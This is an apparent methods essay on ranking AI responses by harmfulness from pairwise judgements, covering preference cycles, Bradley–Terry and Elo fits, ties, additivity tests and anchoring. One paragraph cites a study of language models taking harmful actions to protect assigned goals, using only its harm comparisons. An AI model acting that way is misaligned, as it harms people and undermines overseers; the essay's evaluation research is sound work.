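Suppose a judge compares responses on three criteria: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how many people it would affect. She calls one response more harmful than another if it is worse on at least two of the three.

| Response | Severity | Likelihood | People affected |
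|---|---|---|---|
| Poison recipe | Death | 1% | 10 |
| Bad medical advice | A stay in hospital | 50% | 1 |
| Scam email | Loss of $100 | 10% | 1,000 |

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle even if she makes no mistake and would give the same verdicts tomorrow. Suppose she compares three AI responses on severity, likelihood and number of people harmed, and judges one response worse than another if it is worse on two of the three. A poison recipe is worse than medical advice on severity and number of people harmed, the medical advice is worse than a scam email on severity and likelihood, and the scam email is worse than the poison recipe on likelihood and number of people harmed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) list comparison on several dimensions as one of three known explanations of cycles, citing 1969 work by the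 psychologist Amos Tversky.

She could avoid the cycle by working out the expected harm of each response before comparing them. If she counts a death as 10,000 units of harm, a stay in hospital as 100 and the loss of $100 as 1, the expected harm is 1,000 units for the recipe, 50 for the advice and 100 for the email. Other weights might change the order but could not produce a cycle, because each response would still have a single number.

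Majority voting across criteria also produces cycles in real data about AI models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes between pairs of models on an exam-style benchmark, and found widespread cycles. The test was lenient, since it counted an exam subject as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a cycle. The measures also concern performance and efficiency, not harm.

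A second kind of cycle comes from combining prompts. Here X, Y and Z have a clear order on every prompt:

| | Most harmful | Middle | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | X | Y | Z |
| **Prompt 2** | Y | Z | X |
| **Prompt 3** | Z | X | Y |

System X is worse than Y on prompts 1 and 3, Y is worse than Z on prompts 1 and 2, and Z is worse than X on prompts 2 and 3. These comparisons form a cycle, and each win rate is 2/3. The same table would describe three judges who each have a consistent opinion about a single prompt, so this is a voting problem. Chawla and colleagues trace it to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. It later became known as Condorcet's voting paradox.

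The third kind needs only one judge and one criterion. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical tuberculosis treatments and ranks their possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
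| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

If a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for 58%, and no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for 69%, so the comparisons form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud give ranges instead of single figures because nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes under two treatments, but the cycle remains. A doctor who always switched to the treatment that harmed fewer people could keep switching among the three indefinitely.

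AI systems could easily form a cycle as these treatments do, with prompts in place of patients, because the harm in a system's responses varies from one prompt to the next. Even a judge who measured every response perfectly would then report a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing treatments by their average utility, which can't produce a cycle. With the outcome ranks as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5.

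### What a fitted score hides

A Bradley–Terry fit to the cycle among X, Y and Z gives all three the same score. The best-fitting scores make each system's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each system wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third of those with the other, so it wins half overall, as equal scores predict. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that the best-fitting scores are unique, except that the same constant can be added to each, as long as the comparisons link all the systems together.

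A leaderboard would show X, Y and Z tied at 1,500 points. They would also tie if the judges had tossed coins or found the three systems equally harmful, so readers can see the conflict only in the table of win rates.

The tie at the top also depends on comparing every pair equally often. Hamilton and colleagues prove that if win rates don't fit the model exactly, the scores depend on how often each pair is compared. If the evaluator saves money by never comparing Z with X, the remaining win rates give X 241 points, Y 120 and Z 0. If she skips X against Y instead, Y gets 241 points, Z 120 and X 0, so X goes from most harmful to least harmful without any judge changing a verdict.

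### Telling a cycle from random error

If each pair is judged only once, a cycle in the verdicts is poor evidence of a real cycle. The verdicts on three systems can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so a judge who guesses at random will produce a cycle 25% of the time. Cycles can be common even when the systems have a clear order. In the running example, a cycle among A, B and C has a probability of 4/45 in each direction, so about 18% of sets of three single verdicts would be cycles, even though the Bradley–Terry model describes these judges perfectly.

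A traditional way to summarise cycles is the coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to AI judges. If there is no cycle among three systems, exactly one of them beats both of the others. With $n$ systems, and $s_i$ standing for the number of rivals that system $i$ beats, the number of cyclic triples is therefore

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

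The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of $T$ to the largest possible number of cycles. Twenty-two systems have 1,540 triples, of which at most 440 can be cyclic. If a coin toss decided each judgement, there would be 385 cycles on average, for a coefficient of about 0.13.

This count is cheap, but it can't separate errors from real cycles. For that, the evaluator needs repeated verdicts on each pair. She can then add up the win rates around the cycle:

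$$P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) + P(Z,X)$$

Any consistent order agrees with at most two of the verdicts "X is worse than Y", "Y is worse than Z" and "Z is worse than X". The sum of their probabilities therefore can't exceed 2 if every verdict comes from some consistent order, even if the order changes from one occasion to the next, provided the mix of orders is the same for all three pairs. The three prompts in the table give a sum of exactly 2. The judge who went by a majority of criteria gives all three verdicts every time, so her sum is 3.

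If judges' impressions vary equally around fixed amounts of harm, the three win rates can't all exceed one half, apart from sampling error. If all three exceed one half but their sum is at most 2, a mixture of consistent orders could explain the cycle. A sum above 2 rules out that explanation as well, and suggests that some of the judging follows no order. An evaluator needs a statistical test here too, since a few chance verdicts can push the sum above 2.

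### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge decides which of two responses better follows an instruction. AlpacaEval measures general response quality, so winning here means being better. They compared 20 systems using two judge models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each response.

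They then chose four sets of three systems, with large or small performance gaps between them, and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive. They treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. The table gives their results with and without this rule.

| Gaps between the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
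|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The headline rates are 4.0–8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 20.9–22.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but most of these cases are not cycles. They include patterns such as X tied with Y, Y tied with Z, and X better than Z, which a semiorder allows. Without ties, no rate is above 3%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo no longer looks clearly worse than GPT-4-Turbo.

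Even so, on more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the responses swapped places. Averaging over both arrangements left many results near 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, determined the remaining differences. A judge that always picked the longer response would never produce a cycle, so a perfectly consistent order does not prove that the judge is measuring the right thing.

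Position also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive verdicts. For the three closely matched systems, its preferences were intransitive on 68 instructions, and on 67 of those at least one preference depended on the order of presentation. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and that GPT-4-Turbo's own criteria may sometimes be cyclic, as in rock, paper, scissors. That is possible, but for these systems the only evidence is the one remaining instruction. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its preferences more stable when the responses swapped places, but raised the number of instructions with intransitive preferences from 68 to 153.

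Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole systems when they balanced the order of presentation. When they used a random order and a single call to the judge, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. The few intransitive verdicts on single instructions usually disappear in the average, though the three-prompt example shows that they can persist.

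Even without cycles, the rankings depended on the baseline. AlpacaEval normally ranks systems by their win rate against one fixed rival. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of systems kept the same rank under every baseline. This can happen even when the pairwise results form a single order. For example, X might beat Y 55% of the time, while X beats the baseline 60% of the time and Y beats it 62% of the time. The pairwise results put X first, but win rates against the baseline put Y first. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking somewhat closer to that of human voters, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0% after adjusting for length.

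Both judges are now several generations old. Studies published in 2026 include some newer models, though these too mostly concern the quality of responses. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, and between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% means nearly one cycle for every two documents. Low rates per triple can therefore produce the high share of documents with cycles, which Gupta and Kumar present as a problem that the low rates mask. The uneven spread of cycles across documents is more worrying. For one document, 30.4% of Mistral Small 3.1's triples were cyclic, which is worse than coin tossing would be on average.

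For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples in which two of the verdicts already rule out a cycle, so they aren't comparable with Gupta and Kumar's. They show that more recent judges aren't always more consistent.

A judge with few cycles also does not necessarily give a stable ranking. It could give an order without cycles in every run but change that order each time, while another judge could repeat the same cycle in every run. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models judge which people most urgently needed housing or emergency care. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next, even though it had the most cycles on three of them.

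Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they added people to the comparison, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths predicts that it falls towards zero. I don't think this is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. The smaller groups were random samples from the full set, so the expected share of cyclic triples was the same at every group size, however the verdicts were produced. The equally spaced model predicts a fall only because each new person extends the range of strengths.

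### One order with noise, or several orders?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one set of scores could explain the inconsistencies. They gave four tasks, each with 50 items, to seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. From each pair of items, the models had to choose the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a runaway car should kill. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

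They measured how far the win rates violated strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated how large the violations would be if each item had one score and impressions of all items were equally noisy. The observed violations were too large to fit these assumptions in nearly all cases, even when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

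That example is a cycle, but the overall test also counts violations without one. The earlier lock-picking example would count because one pair was easier to compare than another. A single order could also produce violations if impressions of some items varied much more than impressions of others. The result is therefore strong evidence against equal noise around one set of scores, but weaker evidence that the models have no overall order.

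Chawla and colleagues propose that each AI model mixes several consistent orders, with one applying on each occasion. A Bradley–Terry model with some random guessing then produces the verdict. To check that the extra orders were not just fitting noise, they hid all the verdicts on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single order, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

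The number of orders varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about 4.9, close to the researchers' limit of five. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orders well but was less reliable with five. It also can't distinguish a mixture of orders from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

For some of the moral dilemmas, it seems reasonable to read each order as a system of values. Verdicts from human volunteers split into one group that protected children and pregnant women, another that protected doctors and executives, and a small third group. But the models' judgements of plain facts also required several orders. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two of its orders and forty-first in its main one. An evaluator who finds several orders in a judge's verdicts on harm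 would therefore have to work out whether they reflect different views or confusion about a few items.

None of these studies tests whether judgements of the harmfulness of AI responses form cycles, and evidence about quality is a poor substitute. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and also rated each for safety. In 46.0% of 5,162 votes, the answer they chose was no better on harmlessness than the one they rejected. It was worse in only 4.0%, so in most of the 46.0% the two answers had the same rating and something else decided the vote. Preferences could therefore form a consistent order even if judgements of harm do not, or the other way round.

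*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, which covers 22 harmful outcomes, is more directly relevant. Its scores predicted the direction of nearly all the withheld comparisons, so the judgements probably contain few cycles. But its judges compared descriptions of harms, such as a regulator might list, rather than AI responses, for which a judge has to guess how severe, likely and widespread the harm would be.

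### What to do with ties

Many of the intransitive patterns in Xu and colleagues' results came from ties. Evaluators who let judges declare a tie have to decide how to score it, and the Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to handle them, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

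The simplest solution is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each system. This gives the right win rate if judges who see no difference would choose at random when forced to pick. But it treats 100 ties the same as 50 wins and 50 losses, so the score doesn't distinguish a panel that agrees two systems are equally bad from one that is evenly split.

Two older models treat a tie as a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, judges declare a tie if the difference between their impressions falls below a threshold. In the Davidson model, ties are most likely between systems of equal strength, and the ratio of wins to losses always equals the ratio of strengths. With $v$ for strength and $\nu$ for the tie parameter, the probabilities that $i$ wins outright are

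$$\text{Rao–Kupper: } \frac{v_i}{v_i + \nu v_j} \qquad \text{Davidson: } \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j + \nu\sqrt{v_i v_j}}$$

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that in 100 comparisons judges find X worse 20 times and Y worse 10 times, and declare 70 ties. Fitting this one pair gives:

| Treatment of ties | X's lead over Y in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Half a win and half a loss | 35 |
| Rao–Kupper | 70 |
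| Davidson | 120 |
| Leave ties out | 120 |

All four methods rank X as more harmful, so the order does not depend on which one is used, but the largest gap is more than three times the smallest. Adding 900 prompts on which both systems give the same polite refusal would reduce the first gap from 35 points to about 3.5 but leave the Davidson gap at 120.

Ameli and colleagues found that neither older model fitted the Chatbot Arena votes well when it used one tie parameter for all pairs, and that errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced those errors by a factor of about 100. To avoid fitting a separate parameter for every pair, they calculated each one from values assigned to the two systems. Some pairs evidently tie more often than their scores would suggest.

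Safety comparisons may well show the same pattern. Judges could declare a tie because both responses are harmless, because both are equally harmful, or because they can't compare a racist insult with a recipe for poison. A flexible tie parameter can match how often each pair ties without distinguishing these reasons.

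## Do win rates fit a single additive scale when the order is consistent?

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with ties, found no cycles, and established that judges rank A above B and B above C. An Elo chart implies more than this order. If A is 147 points above B and B is 147 points above C, then A is 294 points above C, and judges should find A worse than C in 84.5% of comparisons. Scores are additive when the gaps between neighbours add up in this way and one link function converts every gap, including the summed ones, into the right win rate. Judges can agree on the order and still give win rates that don't fit any additive scores.

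### Two tables with a clear order

Suppose judges compare each pair 400 times. They find A worse than B in 70% of comparisons, B worse than C in 70%, and A worse than C in 75%. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, so from the first two rates it predicts odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, for A over C. This is a win rate of 84.5%, well above the 75% the judges gave.

Chance affects all three win rates, so the evaluator should allow for error in the prediction as well as in the result. The calculation is simplest in log odds:

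$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} + \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 0.60$$

With $k$ independent votes, an estimated log odds has a variance of about $1/(kp(1-p))$. Adding the three variances gives a standard error of 0.19, so the prediction misses by about three standard errors. A miss this large would happen by chance about once in 500 attempts.

The best Bradley–Terry fit to this table puts neighbouring systems 115 points apart, which implies win rates of 66% for neighbours and 79% for A over C. The fit matches none of the three win rates in the table, but it spreads the error among them.

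A different link function can fit all three win rates exactly if it gives 70% for a gap of one step and 75% for a gap of two. Judges would produce such a curve if they picked at random in 48% of comparisons and otherwise followed a Bradley–Terry model with odds of 7.9 to 1 between neighbours. Each step would then be about 358 Elo points instead of 115. The systems are evenly spaced under both models, since each neighbouring pair has the same win rate. But the curve with random picks is so flat that changing a 70% win rate by one standard error, 2.3 percentage points, changes the estimated gap by about a quarter.

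No link function can fit the next table. The last column gives the win rates from the best Bradley–Terry fit.

| Pair | Judges' win rate | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 67% |
| B over C | 60% | 62% |
| C over D | 60% | 64% |
| A over C | 75% | 77% |
| B over D | 80% | 75% |
| A over D | 85% | 86% |

The order is clear and strong stochastic transitivity holds throughout, but the table fails the quadruple condition. B beats C as often as C beats D, and B beats D 80% of the time. A beats B more often than C beats D, so on an additive scale A should beat C more than 80% of the time, but the judges preferred A only 75% of the time.

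Ruling out every link function takes more votes than ruling out one. The contradiction holds only if the differences between 70% and 60% and between 80% and 75% are both real. With 400 votes per pair, the first difference is three standard errors and the second is 1.7. The evaluator would need about 1,250 votes per pair for the second to reach three standard errors.

### When the fitted scores reverse the order

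A Bradley–Terry fit can also put systems in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows this with a family of three-player games. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. Both probabilities are above one half, so the order is 1, 2, 3. But when $\gamma$ is close to one half and $\delta$ is close to 1, player 2 gets the highest Elo score.

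This happens because the best-fitting scores match win totals, so when every pair plays equally often, the player with more wins gets the higher score. Take $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\delta = 0.95$, with 100 games for each pair:

| | Wins over 1 | Wins over 2 | Wins over 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| **Player 2** | 45 | – | 95 | 140 |
| **Player 3** | 45 | 5 | – | 50 |

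Player 2 finishes about 77 points above player 1, which implies a 61% chance of beating player 1, but the actual chance is 45%. In general, player 1 has $2\gamma$ wins per round and player 2 has $1 - \gamma + \delta$, so the scores reverse the order whenever $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$.

A similar reversal could happen with harm when one pair is much easier to compare than the others, as with the two sets of lock-picking instructions in the earlier example. The table would then fail strong stochastic transitivity, as Bertrand and colleagues' example does. The reversal is impossible if strong stochastic transitivity holds and every pair is compared equally often, because the worse system then wins at least as often as the better one against every rival and can't have fewer wins in total. An evaluator who has checked both conditions can trust the order of her Elo scores, though the four-system table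 shows that she still can't trust the gaps between them.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, show how to recover the order without that condition, provided that the table has no ties or cycles. They take the margin between each win rate and one half, compress large margins more than small ones, and fit Elo scores to the result. If the compression is strong enough, the margins become almost equal and the scores follow the number of rivals each player beats. In the example, player 1 beats two rivals, player 2 beats one and player 3 beats none. The compression discards most of the information about the size of the margins, so the spacing of the new scores is not evidence of an interval scale.

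Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player a second number. One number is the player's strength $s$, and the other, $c$, measures how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When the table has a transitive structure, their simplest model is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c_i c_j (s_i - s_j)}}$$

A given difference in strength then has a large effect between two consistent players and a small effect if either is erratic. With strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21, the model reproduces the three-player table. But strengths of 5, 1 and 0, with consistencies of 0.026, 1.92 and 1.53, reproduce it just as well. The gap between players 1 and 2 equals the gap between players 2 and 3 in the first version and is four times as large in the second. A model that fits the win rates better can therefore constrain the spacing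 of the players less.

Adding the extra number does not always recover the order either. Bertrand and colleagues' method breaks a table into a sum of simpler games. Vadori and Savani construct a transitive game that this method breaks into two cyclic games and no transitive one.

### How much does additivity cost in practice?

Bertrand and colleagues tested whether the additive assumption matters in real games, using tables of results between computer programs playing games such as Go, StarCraft II, Blotto and a simplified form of poker. They hid 20% of the entries, fitted several models to the rest, and compared their predictions for the hidden entries. Averaged over all the games, the two-number model and its extensions predicted better than Elo scores and better than an earlier method that adds cyclic terms to Elo scores and uses more numbers per player.

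The gains were largest for games that experts regard as cyclic, such as Blotto and poker, which a single score cannot represent. The averages are therefore weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that real games are transitive but not additive. The extra numbers also led to overfitting on tables that the researchers had filled at random. They did not improve predictions for Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this.

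In one of their artificial games, the log odds were three quarters additive and one quarter cyclic. Elo scores had a mean squared error of 0.010 on the hidden entries, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Using two numbers per player instead of one barely reduced the mean squared error (to 0.0098), but using four reduced the typical error to about 2.6 points. A modest cyclic component can therefore cause substantial errors that a slightly richer model does not remove.

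Bertrand and colleagues studied human players using 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II games. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, their method found a fully transitive structure. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 meetings per pair. The results show that win rates can follow a clear order without fitting an additive scale, but not how often this happens in judgements of harm, because none of these games involves a judge.

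### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

A poor fit may reflect chance, and an evaluator with hundreds of win rates needs a test that accounts for all of them together. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops one for the Bradley–Terry model. The null hypothesis is that some set of positive strengths reproduces every win rate among the pairs that judges compared. The alternative is that the win rates, taken together, differ by at least a stated amount from those that any set of positive strengths would produce.

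The test uses an imaginary random walk among the systems. Each step selects a rival at random and moves to it if the rival wins a vote against the current system. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the walk spends time at each system in proportion to its strength, and moves between any two systems are equally frequent in both directions. For example, if A has strength 8 and B has strength 4, the walk is at A twice as often as at B, but a step from B is twice as likely to lead to A as a step from A is to lead to B, so the moves balance. If a table of win rates breaks the multiplication condition, the walk makes more moves one way round a loop of systems than the other. The test estimates these imbalances, squares them and adds them up.

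In 2025 Makur and Singh extended the approach to any chosen link function $F$, provided that the curve meets some technical conditions, which Bradley–Terry's and Thurstone's Case V do. Their later test splits the votes in half. It fits scores to one half and uses the other to estimate how far each win rate $p$ is from the fitted prediction $\hat{F}$. If the first system wins $Z$ of $m$ votes in the second half, the pair contributes

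$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{m(m-1)} - 2\hat{F}\,\frac{Z}{m} + \hat{F}^2$$

The first term estimates $p^2$ without bias, so for the given prediction the whole expression equals $(p - \hat{F})^2$ on average. Squaring the observed difference would overstate the misfit, because the observed win rate differs by chance from even a perfect prediction. For example, if the fit predicts 79% and the first system wins 150 of 200 votes, the squared difference is 0.0016. Chance alone would contribute about 0.0009, so the formula gives 0.0007.

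The test sums the contributions of all pairs, in both orders of presentation, into a statistic $T$ and rejects the model if $T$ is too large. Makur and Singh set the cut-off by simulating many tables that obey the model, with the same number of votes per pair as the real data, and taking the 95th percentile of the simulated statistics. In their simulations, the test rejected true models about 5% of the time, as intended. They also prove bounds for an evaluator who checks repeatedly as votes arrive, which would otherwise raise the risk of a false rejection.

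### How small a departure can the tests detect?

A test can err by rejecting a true model (a type I error) or by failing to reject a false one (a type II error). Makur and Singh define the critical threshold as the smallest departure from the model at which some test can keep the worst-case sum of the two error probabilities to one half or less. They measure the departure as the square root of the best-fitting model's summed squared errors, divided by the number of systems $n$. If judges compare every pair, this is close to the model's typical error in a win rate.

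With $k$ comparisons per pair, the critical threshold is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

The formula for the threshold follows from the cut-off for $T$. Random error in the fit adds a term of order $n/k$ to $T$. Dividing by $n^2$, the approximate number of ordered pairs, gives an average squared error of order $1/(nk)$, and the square root of this gives the threshold. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per pair therefore halves the smallest detectable departure. Adding systems also helps, because the number of pairs to check grows faster than the number of scores to fit. Makur and Singh also prove that no test can improve on this $1/\sqrt{nk}$ rate when judges compare every pair.

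The formula omits a constant, but the 2025 simulations suggest a cut-off of about $0.75n/k$ when judges compare every pair. For 22 systems, this cut-off corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points with 200 votes per pair in each order of presentation, and 4.1 points with 20 votes. The test reliably detects only departures somewhat larger than these.

These are averages over the whole table, and they can hide a serious error in a single pair. Suppose that every pair among the 22 systems fits the scale perfectly except one, whose win rate is 20 points away from its prediction. With 200 votes in each order, that pair adds about 0.080 to the statistic, just short of the cut-off of 0.083, so the test would miss the error about half the time. An evaluator who looked at that pair alone would find a discrepancy of about eight standard errors. She should therefore examine any comparison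 that matters to a decision, such as one between two candidates for release, separately from the overall test.

The theory also assumes that votes are independent and that no true win rate is too close to 0 or 100%. Safety evaluations may break the first assumption because the same prompts and judges recur, and the second because some systems are far more harmful than others.

### Results for sports teams and chatbots

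Makur and Singh first applied the Bradley–Terry test to sport. For one-day cricket internationals among eight teams between 1999 and 2017, the test rejected the model for most of the periods they tried, which they attribute partly to home advantage. The model fitted National Football League results much better over short periods but failed over long ones, presumably because teams improve or decline. In their 2025 test on basketball, the model similarly failed as they pooled more seasons.

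They also tested votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which ranks models by the general quality of their answers, not by harm. They started with the five models that appeared most often and added two at a time until they had 21, using at most 200 votes per pair and dropping pairs with fewer than 30. For each set of models, they repeated the test with different random splits of the votes. With few models, about 10% of the results exceeded the cut-off for both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V. With 21 models, about 60% exceeded the Bradley–Terry cut-off, and the departure from Case V was also significant.

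This is good evidence that a single score per model does not fully explain people's votes. Makur and Singh also conclude that groups of about nine models allow accurate modelling, but the growing misfit has another possible explanation. With similar numbers of votes per pair, the test can detect departures about half as large for 21 models as for five, so it would reject more often even if the typical error stayed the same. The 60% comes from repeated splits of one set of votes and would rise with more votes if the same misfit persisted, so it does not measure how wrong the model is.

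The cause of the misfit is also uncertain. Makur and Singh recorded which response came first, but their models assume this does not affect the result, so position bias alone could make the test reject additive scores. To test additivity alone, an evaluator would have to combine the votes from both presentation orders before testing.

No comparable test seems to exist for judgements of how harmful AI responses are. The study that scored 22 harmful outcomes used one comparison per pair, which is too few for the later test, since that requires at least two votes on a pair in the half of the data it uses for checking.

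### Pairs that nobody compared

If judges never compare A with C, no test can show whether the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. Makur and Singh point out that the win rate for such a pair could equal the model's prediction or differ from it by any amount without changing the data. Their tests therefore apply only to the pairs that judges compared.

In the example with win rates of 70%, 70% and 75%, an evaluator who skipped the last comparison, between A and C, would see a perfect fit. Her software would place A 147 points above B and B 147 points above C, and would predict that A beats C 84.5% of the time. Thurstone's Case V would also fit perfectly but predict 85.3%, and the guessing curve would predict 75%. The two observed win rates give no reason to prefer any of these three models.

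Whether the data can reveal a misfit depends on loops. Scores for $n$ systems have $n - 1$ gaps to fit, so if the comparisons link all the systems and cover $m$ pairs, there are

$$m - (n - 1)$$

independent checks on a given link function, apart from checks on the order of presentation. For 22 systems, the number varies greatly with the design:

| Comparisons | Pairs | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
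| Every system with one baseline | 21 | 0 |
| A single ring | 22 | 1 |
| Every system with four others | 44 | 23 |
| Every pair | 231 | 210 |

An evaluator who compares every system only with a baseline gets a perfect Bradley–Terry fit however the judges behave, as long as no win rate is 0 or 100%. Collecting more votes would make the win rates more precise but wouldn't test whether they fit an additive scale. If she can compare only 44 pairs, she should at least choose them so that every system belongs to several loops of comparisons.

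Makur and Singh's results for sparse designs are less complete. When each system meets only a fixed number of rivals, however long the leaderboard, their guarantee corresponds to a typical error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ over the pairs that judges compared. Adding systems does not improve this guarantee, but Makur and Singh have not ruled out a better test.

Their later test works even when the systems fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them. Each group might pass the test, but adding a constant to every score in one group would not change the prediction for any observed pair. A chart could then show a system in one group as more harmful than a system in another, even though no comparison supports that ranking.

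### Why passing is not enough

Bradley–Terry scores can predict win rates closely and still space the systems wrongly. For the four-system table, they correctly predict the more harmful system in all six pairs, and their predicted win rates miss by about 3 percentage points on average. Yet they put C 102 points above D and B only 87 points above C, although judges gave both pairs a win rate of 60%. No additive scores could reproduce the table exactly.

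A test may fail to reject the model only because there were too few votes. With 50 votes per pair instead of 400, the miss in the first example would fall from about three standard errors to about one, and most evaluators would conclude that the model fitted. Telling two plausible curves apart can take far more votes. If neighbouring win rates are 70%, separating the Bradley–Terry prediction of 84.5% from Thurstone's 85.3% by three standard errors would take about 40,000 votes per pair.

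It would be more informative to report how large a departure from additivity the votes are consistent with. If judges had found A worse than C in exactly the predicted 84.5% of comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the direct A–C gap and the sum of the two steps would run from about −200 to +200 Elo points with 50 votes per pair, and from about −70 to +70 with 400. The whole A–C gap is 294 points. Even a very narrow interval around zero would support additivity only for the chosen link function, and would not show whether the scores or the strengths behind them are the better measure of harm.

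## Do scores keep their meaning when the judges, prompts or rivals change?

Even if a scale fits one table of win rates perfectly, its scores may not be comparable with those from the next evaluation. Suppose system A scored 1,600 for harmfulness last year. This year the evaluator uses new judges and prompts and adds new systems, one of which, E, scores 1,650. We can conclude that E is more harmful than A only if both evaluations measured the same quality and used the same zero and unit.

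The quality that a score measures can change while its label stays the same. For example, Anthropic's instruction to prefer less evasive responses seems to have shrunk one of its harmlessness gaps. New prompts can have a similar effect. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard on which language models play ten games against each other. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol once had almost the same overall rating (247 and 243), but Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 matches at four board games and Sol won 118 of their 200 at poker. Which model leads therefore depends on the mix of games. A safety evaluator who replaced prompts about weapons with prompts about harassment could reorder her systems in the same way, and she could not calculate the new order from the old scores.

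### Anchors and the zero

A change in the scale's zero point is much easier to correct. The evaluator includes some of last year's systems, called anchors, in this year's comparisons. If anchor A scores 1,520 this year instead of last year's 1,600, she adds 80 points to every new score, which puts E at 1,730.

This works only if the anchor has not changed. Plomecka and colleagues re-entered Claude Opus 4.6 with updated software for connecting it to the games, and its rating rose by 101 points. The largest change among the models they did not update was 27 points, so most of the rise probably came from the software. Stored responses make safer anchors than live systems because their text never changes. Anthropic's canned refusal is an extreme example, though judges may still come to rate it as more or less harmless.

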